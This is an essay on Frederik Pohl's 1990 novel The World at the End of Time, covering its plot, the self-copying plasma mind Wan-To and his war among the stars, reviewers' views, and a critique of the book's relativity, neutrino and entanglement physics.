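# Frederik Pohl's The World at the End of Time (1990) and its self-copying intelligence inside the stars

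## The novel and its two stories

*The World at the End of Time* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Frederik Pohl (1919–2013). Del Rey, an imprint of Ballantine Books, published it in June 1990 as a 393-page hardback. One main character, Viktor Sorricaine, is a boy travelling from Earth to a colony around another star. The other, Wan-To, is an immensely old mind who lives inside stars and is made of plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas that fills them. He began as a copy of an older mind of the same kind; he is not a machine, and no human made him. He is at war with copies he made of himself for company, and they use stars as weapons, including some near where Viktor settles. Both main characters are still alive when nearly every star in the universe has gone out.

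### Pohl in 1990

Pohl was seventy when the book appeared and had been publishing for more than fifty years. He had been a fan, a literary agent and, from late 1961 to mid-1969, the editor of the magazines *Galaxy* and *If*. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*, his longer fiction improved sharply once he stopped editing full time. *Man Plus* (1976), about a man remade to live on Mars, won the Nebula, which science fiction writers award to one another. *Gateway* (1977), about prospectors who ride abandoned alien ships to destinations they cannot choose, won the Nebula, the Hugo and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Frederik Pohl*. Jack Williamson, who wrote many books with him, called him "the complete science-fictioneer" in a 1977 introduction to Tangent Online's *Classic Frederik Pohl Interview*. Two years before *The World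 at the End of Time*, the pair published *Land's End*, in which the survivors of a cosmic disaster face a godlike alien. The SF Encyclopedia treats the 1990 novel as a return to that theme.

Pohl blogged about his life and career from 2009 until the day he died (Fancyclopedia 3, *The Way the Future Blogs*), but any remarks he made about writing this novel are hard to find. In *Discussion about Frederik Pohl*, Savini (2020) asked a lecturer at the University of Nebraska whether Pohl discovered his endings as he wrote or started from them. The lecturer thought he mostly started from them, and said he wrote four pages a day whatever else was going on. Miquel Barceló also emphasizes this daily quota in his prologue to the Spanish edition, Pohl's *El mundo al final del tiempo* (1990). The novel's title says where the story is going, which fits the lecturer's guess but doesn't prove it.

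### The plot

Nicoll, in *Reviews by Contributor*, describes the humans' plan as nearly perfect, with the unavoidable oversight that nobody knew Wan-To existed. Earth sends three ships, the *Ark*, the *New Mayflower* and the *Argosy*, to a planet some twenty-six light years away that astronomers call Enki and the colonists call Newmanhome. Wan-To and his copies cannot find one another, so they blow up stars, hoping an enemy is inside.

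Viktor arrives on the *New Mayflower* and grows up on Newmanhome, where the colony thrives for some years until an epidemic kills nearly half the colonists. To mislead his rivals, Wan-To has set several groups of stars moving as decoys, and one group includes Newmanhome's sun. Five, a deliberately limited copy of Wan-To made of ordinary matter, is on Nebo, another planet of the same sun, and propels the group from there. The *Argosy* can never catch up with Newmanhome, which is speeding away from it. The sun dims because Five is using the sun's energy for thrust. Far behind, the war reaches Earth's Sun, which explodes, leaving the colonists as the only surviving humans.

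Viktor joins an expedition to Nebo, the source of puzzling radiation. His ship is badly damaged in orbit, and he ends up in its freezers. Rescuers thaw him four hundred local years later, and he finds the colony cold, quarrelsome and devout. The colonists freeze him again for trying to find out why the stars have moved. Four thousand local years after that, he wakes among comfortable people in artificial habitats. He returns to Newmanhome, where a handful of thawed colonists are trying to rebuild, and his fame as a man born on old Earth helps them.

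By now Five's stars have slowed down again, and the universe outside has aged almost to its end. Wan-To is barely surviving among dead stars and black holes when a signal arrives from the system he had forgotten. A few stars are still burning there, so he prepares to move in. He regards the small creatures of matter who live there as irrelevant and expects to destroy them if they become a nuisance.

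### How a human gets to the end of time

Viktor, who was born in Warsaw, reaches the last age of the universe because freezing stops his aging and time dilation slows time for everyone around him, along with their planet and sun.

Time dilation is the slowing of time, relative to the surroundings, for anything that moves close to the speed of light. If *v* is the traveller's speed and *c* the speed of light, outside clocks run faster than the traveller's by a factor of 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 40 per cent of light speed, the colony ships' speed for much of their voyage, according to Pohl, the factor is about 1.09, and the passengers age roughly a month less for each year that passes outside. The factor grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*.

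Pohl's plot needs the colony's time dilation to become extreme. When Viktor wakes from the first of his two long sleeps on the far side of Nebo's trap, the colony is moving so fast that the rest of the universe appears as one bright dot in the sky. The two sleeps together last about 4,400 local years, or about 2,200 Earth years, because a year on Newmanhome has 198 days of twenty-two and a half hours. Physicists commonly estimate that the last ordinary stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years. For Viktor to sleep through that much time, clocks on Newmanhome would have to run, on average, around 45 billion times slower than clocks outside. Relativity allows this if something can accelerate the colony enough. Barceló groups the book with Poul Anderson's *Tau Zero* and a few other stories whose human characters live to see the universe end, and he admits to a weakness for such stories.

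Viktor's sun outlasts heat death, the state in which the stars have burned out and almost no usable energy is left. Energy does useful work only while it flows from somewhere hotter to somewhere colder, and the flow stops once everything is at nearly the same temperature. Pohl introduces the subject early, through Viktor's parents. His father Pal, a navigator and astrophysicist, tells him bedtime stories about the stars. His mother Amelia, an engineer trained in thermodynamics, prefers to talk about the efficiency of heat engines and about entropy, which is roughly a measure of how evenly energy has spread out. Viktor finds her topics duller, although they turn out to determine how the universe ends.

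Near the end of the book, Wan-To lives on the faint energy released by proton decay, the breakdown of protons, which are one of the two kinds of particle in atomic nuclei. Several theories predict this decay, but physicists have never observed it. Their searches put the proton's average lifetime above 10³⁴ years for the forms of decay they have looked for most thoroughly. If Wan-To really depends on this energy, the date is probably far later than the death of the last stars, and the figure of 45 billion years is much too low.

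Plasma is gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, and it is the normal state of matter inside a star. Pohl's narrator introduces it as the fourth state of matter, after solid, liquid and gas, and adds that it is partly energy. A physicist would reject the last claim, since plasma is matter like any other.

There is a fair amount of this sort of instruction in the first chapters. The writer of *The World at the End of Time Book Review*, who enjoyed the novel, found it "mildly didactic regarding stellar astrophysics". Often Viktor is the pupil. Aboard ship he asks a teaching machine how long a light year is, and the machine offers him laps of the drum in which everyone exercises, at forty to the kilometre. He does the multiplication and still cannot picture the answer. (In the Spanish edition the printed answer is also ten times too small; it should be about 379 trillion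 laps.)

### Three societies in one life

Freezing is a simpler device than time dilation, and Pohl describes its risks carefully. The *New Mayflower* carries about eleven hundred sleepers at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, in glass coffins covered in ice, while a few dozen caretakers stay awake. One sleeper in 180 does not revive, and others are said to wake blind or paralysed.

The long second chapter foreshadows, on a smaller scale, what happens to Viktor later. He wakes on his twelfth birthday, decades early, because a star near the ship's course has exploded and its light is pressing on the ship's sail. The old woman looking down at him is Wanda Mei, the little girl whose chocolates he stole. Her parents were afraid of the freezer and kept her awake for the century that he slept through. Viktor cannot forgive her for being old. He is then frozen again, and when he wakes at Newmanhome,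 Wanda is dead and his father, who stayed awake to study the star, has grey hair. The husband of Marie-Claude Stockbridge, the woman Viktor has a crush on, is also dead, one of the roughly one in 180 people who do not survive freezing. Until then, Viktor had thought of freezing as going to bed and getting up in the morning.

He then grows up in a society organized around science, where nearly all the adults who left Earth have advanced training in some branch of it. They settle public questions by voting in open-air meetings, and at one of these a hundred speakers get three minutes each. They are proud of their crops and their power station. Because the planet needs people, they are eager to have children and care little whether the parents are married.

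Pohl shows this colony starting to become the devout one that Viktor finds at his first awakening. After the epidemic, the survivors quarrel over who may be buried in whose grave. Three years after astronomers notice that the stars are shifting, Newmanhome has twenty-eight official religions. They have about fourteen hundred members between them and agree only in rejecting the three thousand colonists who belong to none. Viktor's sister Edwina drifts towards a newer cult, whose followers think that whatever is cooling the sun is divine and that nobody should oppose it. Her husband, an astronomer, thinks they will all die unless someone does. When Viktor is thawed four hundred local years later, a view like Edwina's has prevailed. The colony's factions are religious and discourage anyone from investigating.

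Viktor reaches the third society after his second long sleep. Its people are distant descendants of the colonists and have left the planet for habitats close around Nergal, the system's brown dwarf, a body almost large enough to be a star. Viktor wanted to explore Nergal as a boy but could not get there. Civilisation is now centred there, and its people have advanced technology and are devoted to pleasure and comfort. They find him a curiosity, and he uses their interest in him to rebuild Newmanhome. Barceló thinks that any account of the novel should mention H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, where the traveller also finds that the social tendencies of his own day have produced separate peoples. The comparison is a good one, though Wells's traveller, unlike Viktor, can go home.

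### The alternating chapters

Pohl alternates between the two stories. Of the first ten chapters, the odd-numbered ones follow Wan-To and the even-numbered ones follow Viktor. The Wan-To chapters are much shorter, and time passes much faster in them. In one, Wan-To worries that a rival may have seen him moving about in his star, so he lies low for a few decades until the danger has passed, which Pohl covers in about a paragraph. Pohl takes four chapters to bring Viktor from age twelve to fatherhood and a job at sea.

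Usually a human chapter ends on a puzzle and the next chapter, Wan-To's, opens with the answer. Pal Sorricaine cannot understand why a harmless star exploded, and a few pages later the reader learns that somebody was shooting at Wan-To. Pal later works out that Newmanhome and its neighbours are moving through space, which should be impossible. The following chapter begins with the narrator regretting that Pal will never meet Wan-To, who would have been glad to explain. Sometimes part of the answer comes first. Wan-To is already working on his limited copy, with plans for the system it will occupy, a full chapter before any colonist notices that the stars have shifted.

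This makes the human chapters odd to read, because the suspense is now about the people rather than the mystery. Pal spends years on questions the reader could answer in a sentence, and his failure to answer them is one reason he keeps drinking. One evening on deck, Viktor explains to his small stepdaughter Tanya how the sun burns. When she asks whether it will ever stop, he tells her it won't in their lifetime, and the narrator remarks that he is lying without knowing it.

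In the prologue to Pohl's novel, Barceló describes the colonists as people in the grip of terrible forces they don't know exist. Viktor never learns the explanation, though he comes closest to asking the right question and is frozen for another four thousand years as a result.

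## How Wan-To lives, copies himself and comes to fear his copies

Wan-To lives in a G-3 star, a little heavier than the Sun and a million and a half kilometres across, and fills all of it. His parts are thousands of kilometres apart and signal to each other with neutrinos, almost massless particles that pass through most matter without touching it. The neutrinos work like a person's nerve impulses. Wan-To is everywhere in the star at once, so when he goes from the core to the surface, Pohl explains, he only shifts his attention, like someone looking from one screen to another on a wall of televisions.

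Wan-To enjoys living in his star. The centre is at fifteen million degrees, and he can move to the layers above if that is too hot. He especially likes the convection zone, the outer fifth of the star, where hot gas rises, cools and sinks again. He twists the rising columns so that they collide, and he makes sunspots by holding back the heat under patches of the surface. His eyes are patches of sensitive gas that can watch one faint object for a million years, adding up the light they receive. He is clever and curious, and he has the sense of humour of someone who pulls chairs out from under people. He is also very competitive. He wants to be the best of his kind, and sometimes wants to be the only one when things go badly with the others.

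### The physics

*Book Review* (2020) suggests that Pohl paid attention in science class, and his choice of neutrinos to carry Wan-To's signals partly supports this. Light is useless for sending messages through a star because it bounces from particle to particle, and energy from the Sun's core takes many thousands of years to get out. A neutrino makes the same trip in a little over two seconds. Pohl writes that Wan-To's signals are nearly as quick as those in a human brain. That's about right for neighbouring parts of him, since a signal moving at close to the speed of light covers three thousand kilometres in a hundredth of a second. But a signal needs five seconds to cross the whole star, so any thought that involved all of him would be slow.

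Wan-To would have difficulty receiving the signal, because neutrinos hardly interact with matter, which is also why they cross a star freely. About sixty billion neutrinos from the Sun pass through every square centimetre of the Earth each second, yet Super-Kamiokande, a Japanese detector holding 50,000 tonnes of water, registers only fifteen or twenty a day. Wan-To would also have to pick out the neutrinos carrying his own thoughts from the enormous numbers produced by nuclear fusion in his star. Pohl doesn't explain how plasma could do this.

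Wan-To's telephone is a worse problem. He talks to the other star minds through entangled particles, which Pohl calls Einstein-Rosen-Podolsky pairs. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are. In the novel, doing something to one particle shows up instantly in its twin, and whoever has the twin can read a message from it. Real entanglement doesn't allow this. Suppose Haigh-tik, the first copy Wan-To made, does *x* to his particle, and Wan-To then reads a result *a* from the twin. Quantum mechanics gives *a* the same probability whatever *x* was:

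P(*a* | *x*) = P(*a*)

Wan-To would see random results, and could discover the correlation only by comparing them with Haigh-tik's over an ordinary channel, no faster than light. Pohl knows that quantum effects are probabilistic, and he has Wan-To send each message three times and go with the majority. Repetition helps when a signal is noisy, but this method transmits no signal.

The plot depends on communication through entangled pairs, because it lets the star minds talk without revealing their positions. Wan-To could also use tachyons, hypothetical particles that always travel faster than light, but a receiver can tell which direction they came from.

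Some physicists have taken life inside stars seriously. Lehman College's *For Intelligent Life Beyond Earth, Look to the Stars, Lehman Physicists Say* (2020) describes a paper by two of the college's professors, Luis Anchordoqui and Eugene Chudnovsky. They propose that such life could be built on cosmic strings, thread-like objects that may have formed very early in the universe. If a star captured one, the turbulent plasma would stretch and cut it into a network. Particles called monopoles and semipoles could sit on the strings like beads, and their order could store information, roughly as DNA does. If a chain began to copy itself with occasional errors, it could evolve, using energy from fusion. Chudnovsky suggests that a civilization inside a star might use enough energy to make the star dim early. In the novel, Newmanhome's sun dims for a similar reason, although Five draws the sun's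 energy from outside it.

*dragons egg*, a post about the paper, describes the idea as very speculative and mostly unprovable, and adds that living things aren't needed to explain stars that cool too fast. Nobody has detected a cosmic string or a monopole. These creatures would also be quite unlike Wan-To, since they would be short-lived and become complex over many generations, whereas he is a single individual about ten billion years old.

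### Loneliness and copying

Wan-To's kind began by accident. In a distant galaxy, a star two thousand times as massive as the Sun exploded, and the blast squeezed a cloud of charged gas into something that could think. This first mind had two or three hundred billion badly connected particles and wasn't very clever, but it grew cleverer over the ages. It was alone, so it never bothered to name itself, and eventually it made copies for company. Wan-To believes he was one of them, and Pohl later confirms that he was a nearly exact copy with almost all of his maker's memories.

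That family quarreled and tore apart so many stars that their galaxy became unpleasant to live in. Wan-To moved to the Milky Way, got lonely, and copied himself, as his maker had done. He knows this was foolish, but he sympathizes with his maker, since nobody is happy entirely alone.

The copying itself is easy for him. He takes the lifeless plasma of another star and arranges it on the pattern of his own mind. Haigh-tik, the first, is the most complete copy and the most like him: friendly, sly and very intelligent. After that Wan-To became more careful. Mromm, the next most capable, got a little less than Haigh-tik did, and by the time Wan-To made Ftt and Wan-Wan-Wan he was giving away very little. Wan-Wan-Wan is close to an idiot. (Pohl puts the number of copies at eight in one chapter and ten in a later one, where he names them all.)

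The copies differ in personality as well as power. Wan-To mixed some of their traits at random, so Floom-eppit is a joker, Hghumm is a bore, and Gorrrk won't stop talking. They have also changed since he made them, because even identical copies become different with time and with the chemistry of the stars they live in. Pohl compares this to nature and nurture in humans. Wan-To thinks of them as partly his children, partly his brothers and partly his colleagues.

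In the first chapter Wan-To resolves to make any future companions a little less strong, clever and competitive than he is. He had evidently already started doing this with his later copies. But it is too late to do it with Haigh-tik, who is nearly his equal.

### The war

Wan-To can easily blow up a star. Gravity holds a star together, and he can make the particles that carry gravity, including a kind that repels. A dose of these churns up the core until the star bursts, destroying any organized plasma inside. Pohl takes the particles from Kaluza-Klein theory, a real attempt from the 1920s to unite gravity and electromagnetism by adding an extra dimension to space.

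Finding the right star is much harder. Wan-To realizes that his sunspots might look unnatural from a distance, so he lies low for a few decades. Then it occurs to him that some of his rivals may still be playing with theirs. He searches other stars in blue light, where the spots show up best, and shoots at those with suspicious patterns. When one flares, he is pleased to have removed a threat but a little sorry, because whoever was inside might have been company.

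By the time Wan-To's decoys are moving, the star minds have blown up about eighty stars, six of which he destroyed himself. Two shots have landed close enough to his own star to worry him, so he runs the equivalent of a chi-squared test, which checks whether a pattern could be due to chance. He finds that nobody seems to be aiming at him in particular.

Then seven of the ten copies try to call him, but nothing a copy does now could make Wan-To trust it more. He reasons that the would-be killer is probably among the seven and is calling to find out whether he's still alive. The other three worry him too, because they may be dead or they may be the attackers, keeping quiet so that everyone else thinks they're dead.

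Eventually Wan-To talks to Haigh-tik. Neither accuses the other. Haigh-tik mentions that groups of stars have started moving, and says it would upset him if they wrecked this galaxy too, because he likes where he lives. This sounds like an opening for peace, but Wan-To uses it to ask what sort of star Haigh-tik lives in. Haigh-tik boasts that it's big, hot and new, and Wan-To works out which nearby star fits best and destroys it. When he calls again to check, Haigh-tik answers, because he had lied about his star. Wan-To is disappointed, then amused and rather proud of him.

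Haigh-tik may have meant what he said about the galaxy, even though he lied about his location. A peaceful mind that feared Wan-To would also have lied about that, with good reason.

### Why equals might attack without wanting war

In this illustration, which is not in Pohl's novel, Wan-To and Haigh-tik each choose whether to strike or keep the peace without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much Wan-To values each outcome, and Haigh-tik's values mirror his.

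| | Haigh-tik keeps the peace | Haigh-tik strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wan-To keeps the peace** | 3 | 0 |
| **Wan-To strikes** | 2 | 1 |

Both like peace best, and neither would strike if he were sure of the other. But suppose Wan-To thinks there is a probability *p* that Haigh-tik will strike. Keeping the peace is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and striking is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, which comes to 2 − *p*. Striking is the better choice when

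2 − *p* > 3 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* > ½.

At *p* = 0.4, peace is worth 1.8 and striking 1.6, but at *p* = 0.6, peace is worth 1.2 and striking 1.4. Fear alone can therefore start the war, because Haigh-tik is making the same calculation about Wan-To. If Wan-To expects Haigh-tik to estimate the chance of an attack at above one half, Wan-To should strike even if he's certain that Haigh-tik bears him no grudge.

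Talking ought to lower *p*, but in the novel it can't lower it much. A caller can sound friendly without meaning it, and the listener learns only that he's alive. Wan-To could really convince Haigh-tik only by saying where he lives, because Haigh-tik could then kill him.

The number of copies also matters. If each of the ten independently had only a 7 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one would attack would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. Wan-To could therefore trust each copy fairly well and still feel under threat. The two-player calculation doesn't carry over exactly, because shooting one rival does nothing about the other nine.

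Wan-To takes his likeness to Haigh-tik as a reason for fear. He thinks Haigh-tik is too much like him to fool for long, so sooner or later one of them must destroy the other. He never considers that the likeness could favor peace. If two minds were so alike that they were bound to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes would be 3 each and 1 each, and both should choose peace. He may be right not to rely on the likeness, given the random traits and the billions of years of drift.

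A reader could object that the payoffs make Wan-To look more peaceful than he is. If he values being the only one at, say, 4, he gains more by striking a peaceful rival than by living with him. Striking is then the better choice whatever *p* is, and reassurance would make no difference. Pohl gives evidence both ways. Wan-To thinks how pleasant it would be if they could all live together in peace, and he seems to mean it, but he then blows up three more stars to take his mind off the subject. The example probably fits him when he's lonely but not when he feels competitive.

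### Five and the decoys

Wan-To's cleverest move in the war is to use a group of accelerating stars as decoys. A rival who sees them accelerate for no natural reason will guess that Wan-To is fleeing inside one of them and will waste his fire on the whole group.

The plan needs machinery close to the stars. Another plasma mind would attract attention, but Wan-To's kind take no interest in solid matter, so a mind made of it could work unnoticed. He has built two unusual copies before. One lived in a cold cloud of gas and had so little energy that it was hopelessly slow. The other lived on an asteroid, and he found it so repulsive that he destroyed it after a couple of centuries. Now he uses the same skills to build a tool, working through an entangled pair he placed in the system long before. Pohl compares the job to heart surgery with a probe threaded up from the groin. The tool has just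 enough intelligence to do what Wan-To wants.

He then makes a partial copy of himself, inside his own star, to repeat the job elsewhere. Soon five groups of stars are moving, the smallest with half a dozen stars and the largest with more than a hundred. Each group is controlled by a copy made of matter, one of which is Five, on Nebo. The rivals fall for the decoys, destroying two groups completely and attacking two more, including Five's, where only two stars are damaged.

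This makes the copy safe, and Wan-To knows that Five will never threaten him. Pohl compares Five's obedience to the beating of an animal's heart, which doesn't depend on fear of the animal's anger. But Five is terrible company. It takes a very long time to produce a sentence and has little to say, and Wan-To loses interest after a few questions. The qualities that would make a copy worth talking to seem to be the ones that make it dangerous.

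Five can make decisions despite its limits. Wan-To gives it a goal and leaves the details to it, like a lieutenant telling his sergeant to get a flagpole up. He hasn't programmed it to ask questions, so Five has to decide by itself whether the planets, moons and comets should come along with the stars. It plays safe and takes everything, about half a million bodies, including Newmanhome.

The weaker plasma copies are a compromise between Haigh-tik and Five. Their weakness makes Wan-To safer but doesn't protect them from their stronger siblings, and they do badly. Ftt and Pooketih, neither of whom frightens Wan-To much, are among the three who never call. Wan-Wan-Wan does call, but he doesn't answer when Wan-To calls him later. Wan-To is furious that anyone would stoop to killing the poor thing, then admits that any of them might have done it, himself included.

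By the end only one star mind remains, according to Dalibor, a Czech reader, in a Goodreads review of *The World at the End of Time*. He doesn't say how many of the others died in the fighting and how many ran out of stars. In his summary, the signal that reaches Wan-To near the end is Five's last report, sent before it switched itself off. If so, the most limited copy served Wan-To best, and he hopes to live in the stars he sent away to draw fire.

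### Is Wan-To too childish?

Several readers find all this hard to believe of a mind so old. Matthew, on Goodreads, liked the book but complained mainly that its billion-year-old intelligences behave like "precocious toddlers and teens". Charles Daney lists jealousy, paranoia and boredom among their traits and thinks that, apart from driving the plot, they may be most useful as comic relief. Antoni, writing in Catalan, makes the fullest case. He accepts that Wan-To's knowledge and perception are far from human, but says Wan-To behaves toward his relatives and offspring like a human child at play. He also thinks Pohl's constant comparisons with people make the scenes easier to follow but make such a vast being seem smaller. He prefers the cosmic creature in *Up the Walls of the World*, by Alice Sheldon, who published as James Tiptree Jr.

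In *The World at the End of Time Book Review*, Ben Espen agrees that Wan-To has "the ethics of a toddler" and finds this plausible. People grow up because somebody older raises them, they suffer for their mistakes, and they see others manage better. Wan-To had no upbringing, he knows very few beings like himself, and hardly anything happens to him despite his long life.

Espen thinks of Wan-To as a fallen angel and compares him to the angels of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who used them as a thought experiment about what a mind without a body would be like. Such a mind could hardly change, since changing from one form into another is something that matter does. In the tradition Espen has in mind, an angel chooses only once and can't repent later, as a human can even after a lifetime of mistakes. Wan-To does have a body, so he can change a little, but very slowly.

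Wan-To started life with nearly all of an adult's memories, so he skipped childhood. Pohl also mentions that Wan-To is still quite young by his own standards, since he means to live far longer than the universe has existed. He has already watched one family of star minds ruin a galaxy, and then started another family. That experience taught him to make weaker copies, but it doesn't seem to have occurred to him to become someone a strong copy could safely trust.

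Espen's reply also leaves part of Antoni's objection unanswered. It explains why Wan-To never grew up, but not why he had a human child's feelings to begin with. Humans get lonely because their ancestors survived in groups. The first star mind had no ancestors and no group, but Pohl makes it lonely anyway, presumably because without loneliness it would make no copies and there would be no war.

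## How Wan-To's war destroys people he does not know exist

In the first chapter, some of Wan-To's copies suspect that solid matter might have produced intelligence somewhere. Wan-To sometimes suspects it too, but he is sure that nothing made of matter could be important on a cosmic scale. In the next chapter, his war disturbs a ship full of intelligent creatures made of matter.

### Innocent bystanders

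The exploding star that wakes Viktor is five light years from the *New Mayflower*. The explosion pushes the ship off course and slows it too soon. The navigators can correct this with the engine, but that burns antimatter meant to power the colony later. Pal Sorricaine spends sixteen years studying the star, hoping that astronomers will name its type after him. Marie-Claude Stockbridge's husband, Werner, survives his first freezing but dies in a second, which he needed only because the explosion had woken the family early. He is arguably the war's first human casualty in the book.

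When Wan-To starts planning his decoys, the narrator excuses him by saying that civilians always get the worst of a war and that nobody can blame him for what happens to innocent bystanders he has never heard of. The next chapter opens by introducing Pal as the innocent bystander. The excuse fails in chapter 7, where Wan-To doesn't notice that one of the moving groups includes Newmanhome's sun, and Pohl adds that he wouldn't have cared if he had.

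Because of the decoys, the colony loses its third ship. The *Argosy* carries more than three thousand frozen passengers, among them friends and relatives of the colonists, and the equipment for making more antimatter. Its messages take about a year to arrive, so cheerful reports keep coming in after the colonists have realized that the ship can never reach them, and only later do the messages become panicked.

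Then the cold comes, and farmers on the southern continent lose their spring wheat, people abandon the islands, and residents of the main town start digging in underground. Viktor gets home for his daughter Quinn's birthday and finds her building a snowman, on a planet where people used to wear shorts all year. But a fungus that surveyors brought back from an unexplored continent, not Wan-To's war, causes the colony's deadliest disaster, an epidemic that kills 2,800 people.

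Pohl reports Earth's destruction in a single sentence at the end of chapter 9. As Pal had wished, Earth's astronomers adopted the name "Sorricaine-Mtiga" for the exploding stars, after him and his colleague Frances Mtiga, and used it until their own Sun exploded. Pohl doesn't say there who made the Sun explode. Wan-To's statistics had shown that the explosions were more or less random, so Earth was probably just unlucky.

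### The attack from Nebo

As the sun dims, the colony needs more power, and the antimatter aboard the *New Mayflower* is running out. Viktor, his wife Reesa and a few others go up to the abandoned *Ark* to transfer its spare fuel. Reesa and some of the crew plan to take the *Ark* to Nebo afterward, although the colony has refused to send anyone there. They keep this plan from Viktor at first.

The trip takes 120 days. Radar shows trumpet-shaped structures on Nebo that all point at the sun, and Viktor realizes his father was right to connect the planet with the moving stars. Four crew members set off for the surface in the lander, and Five opens fire.

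Pohl tells this scene twice. In the human version, the shots tear the *Ark* open, blind Captain Bu and kill everyone else aboard except Viktor and Reesa. Viktor wants to set off the remaining antimatter and scorch half the planet with radiation. Bu talks him out of it, saying that they can't reach the controls and that an explosion would only prove that humans are dangerous, so whoever lives on Nebo might punish Newmanhome. Then Bu, working by touch, freezes Viktor and Reesa and stays behind to die.

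Five has instructions to protect itself against any threat. It tells Wan-To, with no mention of anger, that the ship's antimatter and the forces it generated could have endangered the mission. So Bu had guessed well about what would provoke an attack. Five wasn't entirely wrong about the antimatter, although Viktor thought of using it as a weapon only after Five had shot at him.

Five treats the lander differently. After disabling it, Five catches it and lowers it to the ground. Inside, Five finds soft, wet objects that talk to each other by sound. It decides they are harmless, helps them survive, and then asks Wan-To whether it may keep watching them. Pohl hints that Five would like company, and remarks that Wan-To has never heard of pets. Five kills people when it thinks they threaten its task, but otherwise it seems to like them.

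### What Wan-To does when he finds out

Five's reports end Wan-To's ignorance long before the end of the book. In the first, Five mentions that some small pieces of matter appear to be alive. Its description would have made a biologist think of mosses, bacteria, invertebrates and a few flowering plants. Wan-To is intrigued, and works out that such life could have started by accident, much as his own kind did. But he sees no way it could ever affect him, so he concludes that it doesn't matter.

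Wan-To reacts the same way to the humans. The antimatter astonishes him, and he makes Five confirm that the ship can do no more harm. He calls the people from the lander useless and lets Five keep them because he can't think of a reason not to. He seems to judge a thing's importance by what it could do to him. Humans are unimportant by that standard, so meeting some doesn't change the opinion he held in chapter 1.

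Wan-To asks Pooketih, one of his weaker copies, whether he has ever come across living matter. Pooketih hasn't, but he remembers that Floom-eppit, the joker, once found some on a planet of the star he was living in. It annoyed him, so he left and blew up the star. Pooketih wonders whether one of the other copies could have mistaken this for an attack. Wan-To asks who would be that stupid, though he knows he made several of them stupid on purpose. If Pooketih is right, which Pohl leaves as a guess, the war that destroyed Earth may have started when Floom-eppit blew up that star.

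### How the survivors stop asking

Even the first colonists, who are scientists, keep putting off investigating. When a star explodes in Newmanhome's sky, Pal wants the crews in orbit to observe it at once. The colony meets and decides that they must finish the power link first. That takes ten days, and by then Pal has lost the most valuable observations. Nobody thinks the odd readings from Nebo are important enough to spend scarce working hours on. These priorities are sensible for a colony short of power and people, but they leave it knowing very little when the stars begin to move.

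After that, the problem is harder to face, because what the colonists are seeing is impossible according to the science that brought them to Newmanhome. According to Pohl, they can live with this only by not thinking about it. At a public meeting Freddy Stockbridge, who has made himself a priest, asks what is really happening. Pal describes what the astronomers have measured and says that God knows the cause. Freddy agrees, but means it literally. Pal later suspects a link with Nebo, but the council won't spare a probe to investigate.

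Four hundred local years later, religion dominates society. One Goodreads reader describes the society Viktor finds when he first wakes as authoritarian. Charles Daney, another reviewer there, finds the sects comical and not very different from real religions. Pohl treats their origins more sympathetically, because their founders had seen the laws of physics apparently fail.

The comfortable society that Viktor meets after his second sleep doesn't seem to forbid questions, and its people have the technology to investigate. Yet Daney calls them oblivious to the near-total ruin of the universe around them. They are still curious about some things. Joseph Sobanski, also on Goodreads, quotes the scientist who becomes Viktor's partner, who very much wants to know how people from Old Earth made love. To her, the moving stars are ancient history and the crisis they caused is over. Unfortunately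 for her people, Wan-To is about to remember where he sent the stars.

### Forty billion years or 10⁴⁰?

Time dilation keeps the colony's suns young, as Publishers Weekly's *Bth-World at End/Time* (1990) points out, but reviewers disagree about how much the rest of the universe ages. *Book Review* gives a figure of forty billion years, and Daney gives 10⁴⁰ years. Both give about four thousand years for the colony.

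Daney's figure fits the story, but forty billion years doesn't, because the sky would still be full of stars and Wan-To couldn't be living on proton decay. In 2020, physicists at Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in Japan, reported that if protons decay into a positron and a neutral pion, as many theories predict, they last more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on average. At that rate, fewer than two protons in 10²⁴ would have decayed after forty billion years.

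By contrast, 10⁴⁰ years leaves plenty of time. Daney says that almost all protons have gone by the end. If "almost all" means 99 per cent, and τ is the average lifetime, then

e^(−10⁴⁰/τ) = 0.01, so τ ≈ 2.2 × 10³⁹ years.

That is about ninety thousand times longer than the experimental limit, so the experiments allow it.

Now take the colony's side. Dividing each figure by four thousand gives the average slowing of its clocks, γ. (If the four thousand are Newmanhome's short years, γ roughly doubles, which changes nothing important.) For large γ, the colony's speed *v* falls short of the speed of light *c* by

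1 − *v*/*c* ≈ 1/(2γ²).

The table treats the speed as constant and ignores the expansion of the universe. It also compares the colony with a beam of light that sets off at the same time, over the whole journey. The last row shows how long the colony would need to reach such a speed at a steady 1 *g*, the acceleration of gravity on Earth.

| | Forty billion years | 10⁴⁰ years |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowing, γ | 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ |
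| Shortfall from light speed, 1 − *v*/*c* | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |
| Light beam's lead at the finish | about 1.9 billion km | less than a hundredth of a proton's width |
| Time to reach this speed at 1 *g*, by colony clocks | 16 years | 82 years |

The last row makes Pohl's scenario look surprisingly plausible. A few decades of ordinary acceleration are enough, and the novel allows four thousand years. The colonists wouldn't feel it, because Five creates a gravitational well that the whole group falls into, and people in free fall feel no acceleration.

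The trouble is energy, which Pohl says comes from the stars themselves. When a star fuses hydrogen into helium, at most about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass turns into energy. Suppose that Five could fuse all of a star's hydrogen and send the energy out behind it as a perfect beam of light. Light with energy *E* carries momentum *E*/*c*, so a star of mass *M* would reach

*v* ≈ 0.007*Mc*²/(*Mc*) = 0.007*c*.

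At 0.7 per cent of light speed, the time dilation factor γ is about 1.000025. Over four thousand years, the colonists would age five weeks less than everyone else, and they would have no sun left.

The star could supply far less than this in the time available. Wan-To's star, like the Sun, turns about four million tonnes of its mass into energy every second. If Five used all the light of such a star throughout Viktor's two sleeps, about 2,200 Earth years, the star would end up moving at only four or five centimetres a second. Even the smaller γ in the table would require ten million times as much energy as the star's entire mass contains.

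A different engine wouldn't help, since the energy would still have to come from somewhere. Pohl does try to account for this energy by dimming the suns. He gets the direction of the effect right, but the amount is far off.

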